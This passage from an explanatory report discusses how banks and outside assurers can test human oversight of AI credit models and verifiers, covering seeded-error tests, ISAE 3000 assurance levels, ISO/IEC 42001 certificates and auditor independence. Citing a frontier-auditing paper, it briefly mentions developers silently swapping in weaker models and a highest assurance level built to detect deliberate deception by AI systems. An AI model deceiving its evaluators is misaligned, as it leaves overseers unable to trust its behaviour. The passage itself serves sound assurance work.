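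The bank should therefore test the verifier alone, the officers alone and the two together. Gan and Gan give a benchmark for the combination. If the officers and the verifier have independent evidence and the officers make full use of both, the square of the combined *d′* score equals the sum of the squares of the separate scores. Officers who score 1.645 alone and a verifier that scores 2.5 should reach about 2.99 together. At a false alarm rate of 5%, this would raise detection from 50% for the officers alone to 91%. A lower combined score suggests that their evidence overlaps or that officers are deferring to the verifier.

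A good automated verifier can also leave a bank exposed when it fails. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with the best verifier detected 99.3% of errors while the verifier worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With the weakest verifier, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a bank can measure its own detection rates by occasionally seeding errors with the verifier switched off.

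### What an independent assurer can say

Once the bank has its results, an outsider can judge whether to believe them. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. It distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the assurer gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the bank has fairly stated its residual error rate as 0.8%. For limited assurance, she does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. She might conclude only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest that the figure is materially misstated. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from a British accountancy body, stresses that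 even reasonable assurance is never absolute.

Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a fixed statistical confidence level such as 95%, because assurers use professional judgement to decide how much risk is acceptable. An assurer could also give either level of assurance about a poor result, such as a finding that a bank's officers catch only 6% of errors.

The assurer also needs clear criteria. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a report warning that, without them, conclusions about qualities such as fairness are open to individual interpretation. "Effective human oversight" is also open to interpretation. The assurer can test a more specific claim, such as that officers catch at least half of certain listed errors and reverse no more than 1% of correct outputs.

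Under ISAE 3000, consulting and agreed-upon procedures are not assurance. In agreed-upon procedures, an accountant might count how many seeded errors officers caught, but would not draw a conclusion. The terminology is still unsettled. An executive quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* calls her company's product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in some places.

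A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, provides even less information about the officers' detection rate. It can show that a bank has an organised system for managing AI, but EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* points out that it does not test whether oversight of a particular model works. EthicAI sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the gap. However, *AI assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in the professional-services magazine Compact, similarly says that ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for auditing these management systems, does not cover the assurance of individual AI systems. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate whether its officers caught 60% of errors or 6%.

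### Access to vendors' models, and who pays

An assurer can run a seeded test without looking inside the model, since she needs only its outputs and the people who use them. This is especially useful when a vendor keeps its formula secret. To explain why the model is wrong, or to predict how it will behave in a recession, she may also need its training data, documentation and test results. The bank has the most leverage to secure that access before it signs the contract.

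*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles that outside evaluators face with the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers usually restrict access and sometimes substitute a weaker model without notice when their systems are busy. An update during an evaluation can invalidate the results. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest typically involves a few weeks of testing, with access to several versions of a model and limited non-public information. The highest involves continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they could benefit from the demand for audits they hope to create.

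They also argue that a conclusion should lapse when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, which could happen within days. To check a credit model, the bank could resubmit the same 200 old applications every night and compare the scores. A change would show that the vendor had altered something and that the last seeded test might no longer apply. Identical scores would be reassuring but not conclusive, because an update might affect only applicants unlike those 200.

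Whoever pays the assurer may influence the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that assurers who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may approve everything. They say insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund the work instead, but they see too little evidence to recommend one arrangement. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. It also suggests an oversight board that could stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

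That last restriction would affect firms that sell both advice and assurance. Deloitte (2026), for example, advertises both services for AI. A firm can offer them to different clients without a conflict, but a firm that designed a bank's review process has an obvious reason to find that the process works.

A bank's internal auditors can run the test too, though they also depend on the bank for their pay. They should at least choose the seeded errors themselves and report the results directly to the board. If the manager who set the two-minute limit chose the errors, she could fill the test with easy ones, such as impossible birth dates, and report a detection rate close to 100%.
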